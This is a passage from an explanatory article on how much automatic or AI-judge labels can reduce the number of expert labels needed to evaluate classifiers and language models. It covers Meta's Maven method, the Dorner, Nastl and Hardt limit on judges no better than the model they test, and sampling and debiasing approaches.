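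The same rule applies to comparisons between two systems. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied programs that translate the same passages. For each passage, they calculated the difference between two programs' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between these two sets of differences. If the squared correlation is 0.4, the company needs about 40% fewer human labels. Because the correlation is squared, an automatic score that tends to fall when human scores rise is just as useful as one that rises with them.

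### Maven, a method used at Meta

*Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) describes Maven, a Bayesian model that estimates how well a classifier performs from crowd labels on many items and expert labels on fewer. A Bayesian model starts with assumptions about unknown quantities and revises them as data, in this case labels, arrive. Meta uses Maven to evaluate classifiers in its products.

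Maven also uses the classifier's own scores, as an earlier Meta system did. In *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues estimated how common each category is and how accurate raters are at different classifier scores. For example, when a classifier looks for posts that break a platform's rules, raters may judge posts with very high or very low scores well and make most of their mistakes on the posts in between. A system with these estimates can give less weight to crowd labels on posts with middling scores.

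Maven uses the ranking of the scores instead of their values. It treats two classifiers alike if they put posts in the same order, even if one gives a typical offending post 0.9 and the other 0.6. Maven can also fill in the expert labels that the company didn't buy and use them to estimate measures besides accuracy, such as the share of offending posts that the classifier catches.

In a test on one classifier in use at a large technology company, Maven's estimate was indistinguishable from the one based on expert labels alone and had the same variance, but its labels cost 42% less, which gives about 1.7 times as much precision per dollar. This is weak evidence of what another company would save, because it comes from a single classifier and the 42% figure appears in the abstract on the conference's website but not in the published abstract. Maven also relies on more assumptions than prediction-powered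 inference, which is unbiased as long as the sample is random. If raters make a kind of mistake that Maven's Bayesian model doesn't allow for, its estimate may be wrong even though it looks precise.

### A judge no better than the model it tests

Companies most want help from AI judges when they test their newest models, which may be more capable than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that judges can't save many reference labels in this case. They assume yes-or-no labels and a random sample of items with reference labels. If the judge agrees with the reference labels no more often than the model's answers are good, no unbiased method can reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than half. This is true even if the judge labels unlimited items for free.

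The proof has two parts. First, no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so the saving is at most ρ². Second, ρ² is at most 0.5 under the condition on the judge's accuracy.

A small calculation helps to explain the second part. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good and the judge is also right 90% of the time. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model does. It may catch all of the model's bad answers, but in that case its own mistakes must all be good answers that it rejects. If it misses some of the bad ones, it catches fewer and still rejects some good ones. Either way, at least half of the answers it rejects are good. How much it helps depends on which mistakes it makes:

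| Judge's mistakes | Answers the judge approves | Expert labels saved, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All are bad answers it approves | 100% | 0% |
| Half of each kind | 90% | 20% |
| All are good answers it rejects | 80% | 44% |

All three judges agree with the experts 90% of the time, even though the first approves everything and provides no information.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test in which experts had compared chatbots' answers. The most that each judge could save was less than half, and often well under half on MMLU. The one exception was when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting judges express uncertainty instead of answering only yes or no brought somewhat larger savings, but the limit still held for the strongest models. In earlier studies that they review, adding AI labels had rarely helped more than adding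 50% more reference labels would have.

A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more reference labels. At best, the company needs a quarter as many labels if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and a twentieth as many if it makes a tenth as many mistakes.

Skipping the correction can be worse than paying for it, because an uncorrected judge can rank strong models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge chooses between two options and is wrong on 20% of questions. Model A is right wherever the judge is right and on half of the rest, so its true accuracy is 90%. Model B is always right. Model A agrees with the judge on 90% of questions and model B on only 80%, so the judge ranks A first. Dorner and colleagues found the same reversal on MMLU when GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, judged Claude Sonnet and simulated versions of it with some wrong answers corrected.

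The theorem also covers crowd workers. If their majority answer is right less often than the model, the company can at best halve the number of expert labels it needs, however many crowd labels it buys.

### What the limit means for testing strong models

A company that would need 2,000 expert labels at $15 each saves a worthwhile $15,000 by halving the number. But each label still costs about as much as before, and the price may rise as models improve, because fewer people can judge the hardest answers.

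The limit can apply to safety tests even when judging is easy, because it depends on how often the model's answers are good. If 99% of a chatbot's answers are safe, a judge that is right 98% of the time is subject to the limit, no matter how much more capable it is than the chatbot. If that judge catches every unsafe answer and wrongly flags about 2% of all answers, it saves at most a third of the expert labels.

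Dorner and colleagues describe several ways to get around the limit. Judging may be much easier than answering, for example when the judge can compare the answer with a stored solution. A company may have enough data to train a specialised judge. It can also stop choosing items uniformly at random. In the safety example, experts could label all of the flagged answers and only a sample of the rest. That sample can't be very small, because even if experts find nothing unsafe among 300 unflagged answers, the true rate among such answers could still be as high as 1%, the same as the rate the company wants to measure.

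Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this last idea into a general method. An item's chance of going to an expert rises with the square root of the cheap label's expected squared error, and items whose cheap labels are most likely to be wrong always go to an expert. Sending doubtful items to experts more often would bias the estimated score, so the method divides each correction by the item's chance of selection. A correction on an item with a 5% chance therefore counts 20 times.

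On data from Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of five points, but both raters were AI models. The "expert" was Gemini 1.5 Flash, run ten times per item, and the cheap rater was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's labels. The method also helped on a question-answering test with human labels, but choosing items by uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random, because the cheap rater's uncertainty varied too little between items and predicted its errors poorly.

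Kim's calculations also suggest modest gains from using different sampling rates for different kinds of items. This saves up to 12.9% of the human ratings if ρ² is 0.8 for one kind of item and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% if the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

Newer judges don't necessarily save more human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labeled about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots and agreed with the human preferences 68% of the time. If a chatbot wins half of its comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ² is (2 × 0.68 − 1)², or about 0.13, so the judge would save only 13% of the human labels. People also disagree with each other about such comparisons, and no judge can predict the part of a vote that depends on who happened to cast it. The researchers try to save more labels by training a classifier to predict where the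 judge and people will agree, and using only the AI labels for those comparisons.

Another approach is to estimate how often the judge approves bad answers and rejects good ones, then correct its average for both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that this can be more precise than using human labels alone, with the clearest advantage when about half of the answers are good. This is consistent with the limit, since the strongest models usually score well above half. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two error rates into the estimate and assumes bounds on how bad the judge can be. Such outside knowledge could allow larger savings than the theorem permits, but if the assumed bounds are wrong, the score may be wrong too.

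A company still needs reference labels even if it corrects the judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. Long answers may win because the judge overrates length or because they are better, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that it is impossible to tell which from the judge's comparisons alone. Among 15 judges, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so applying a standard correction to every judge would introduce errors in some of them.
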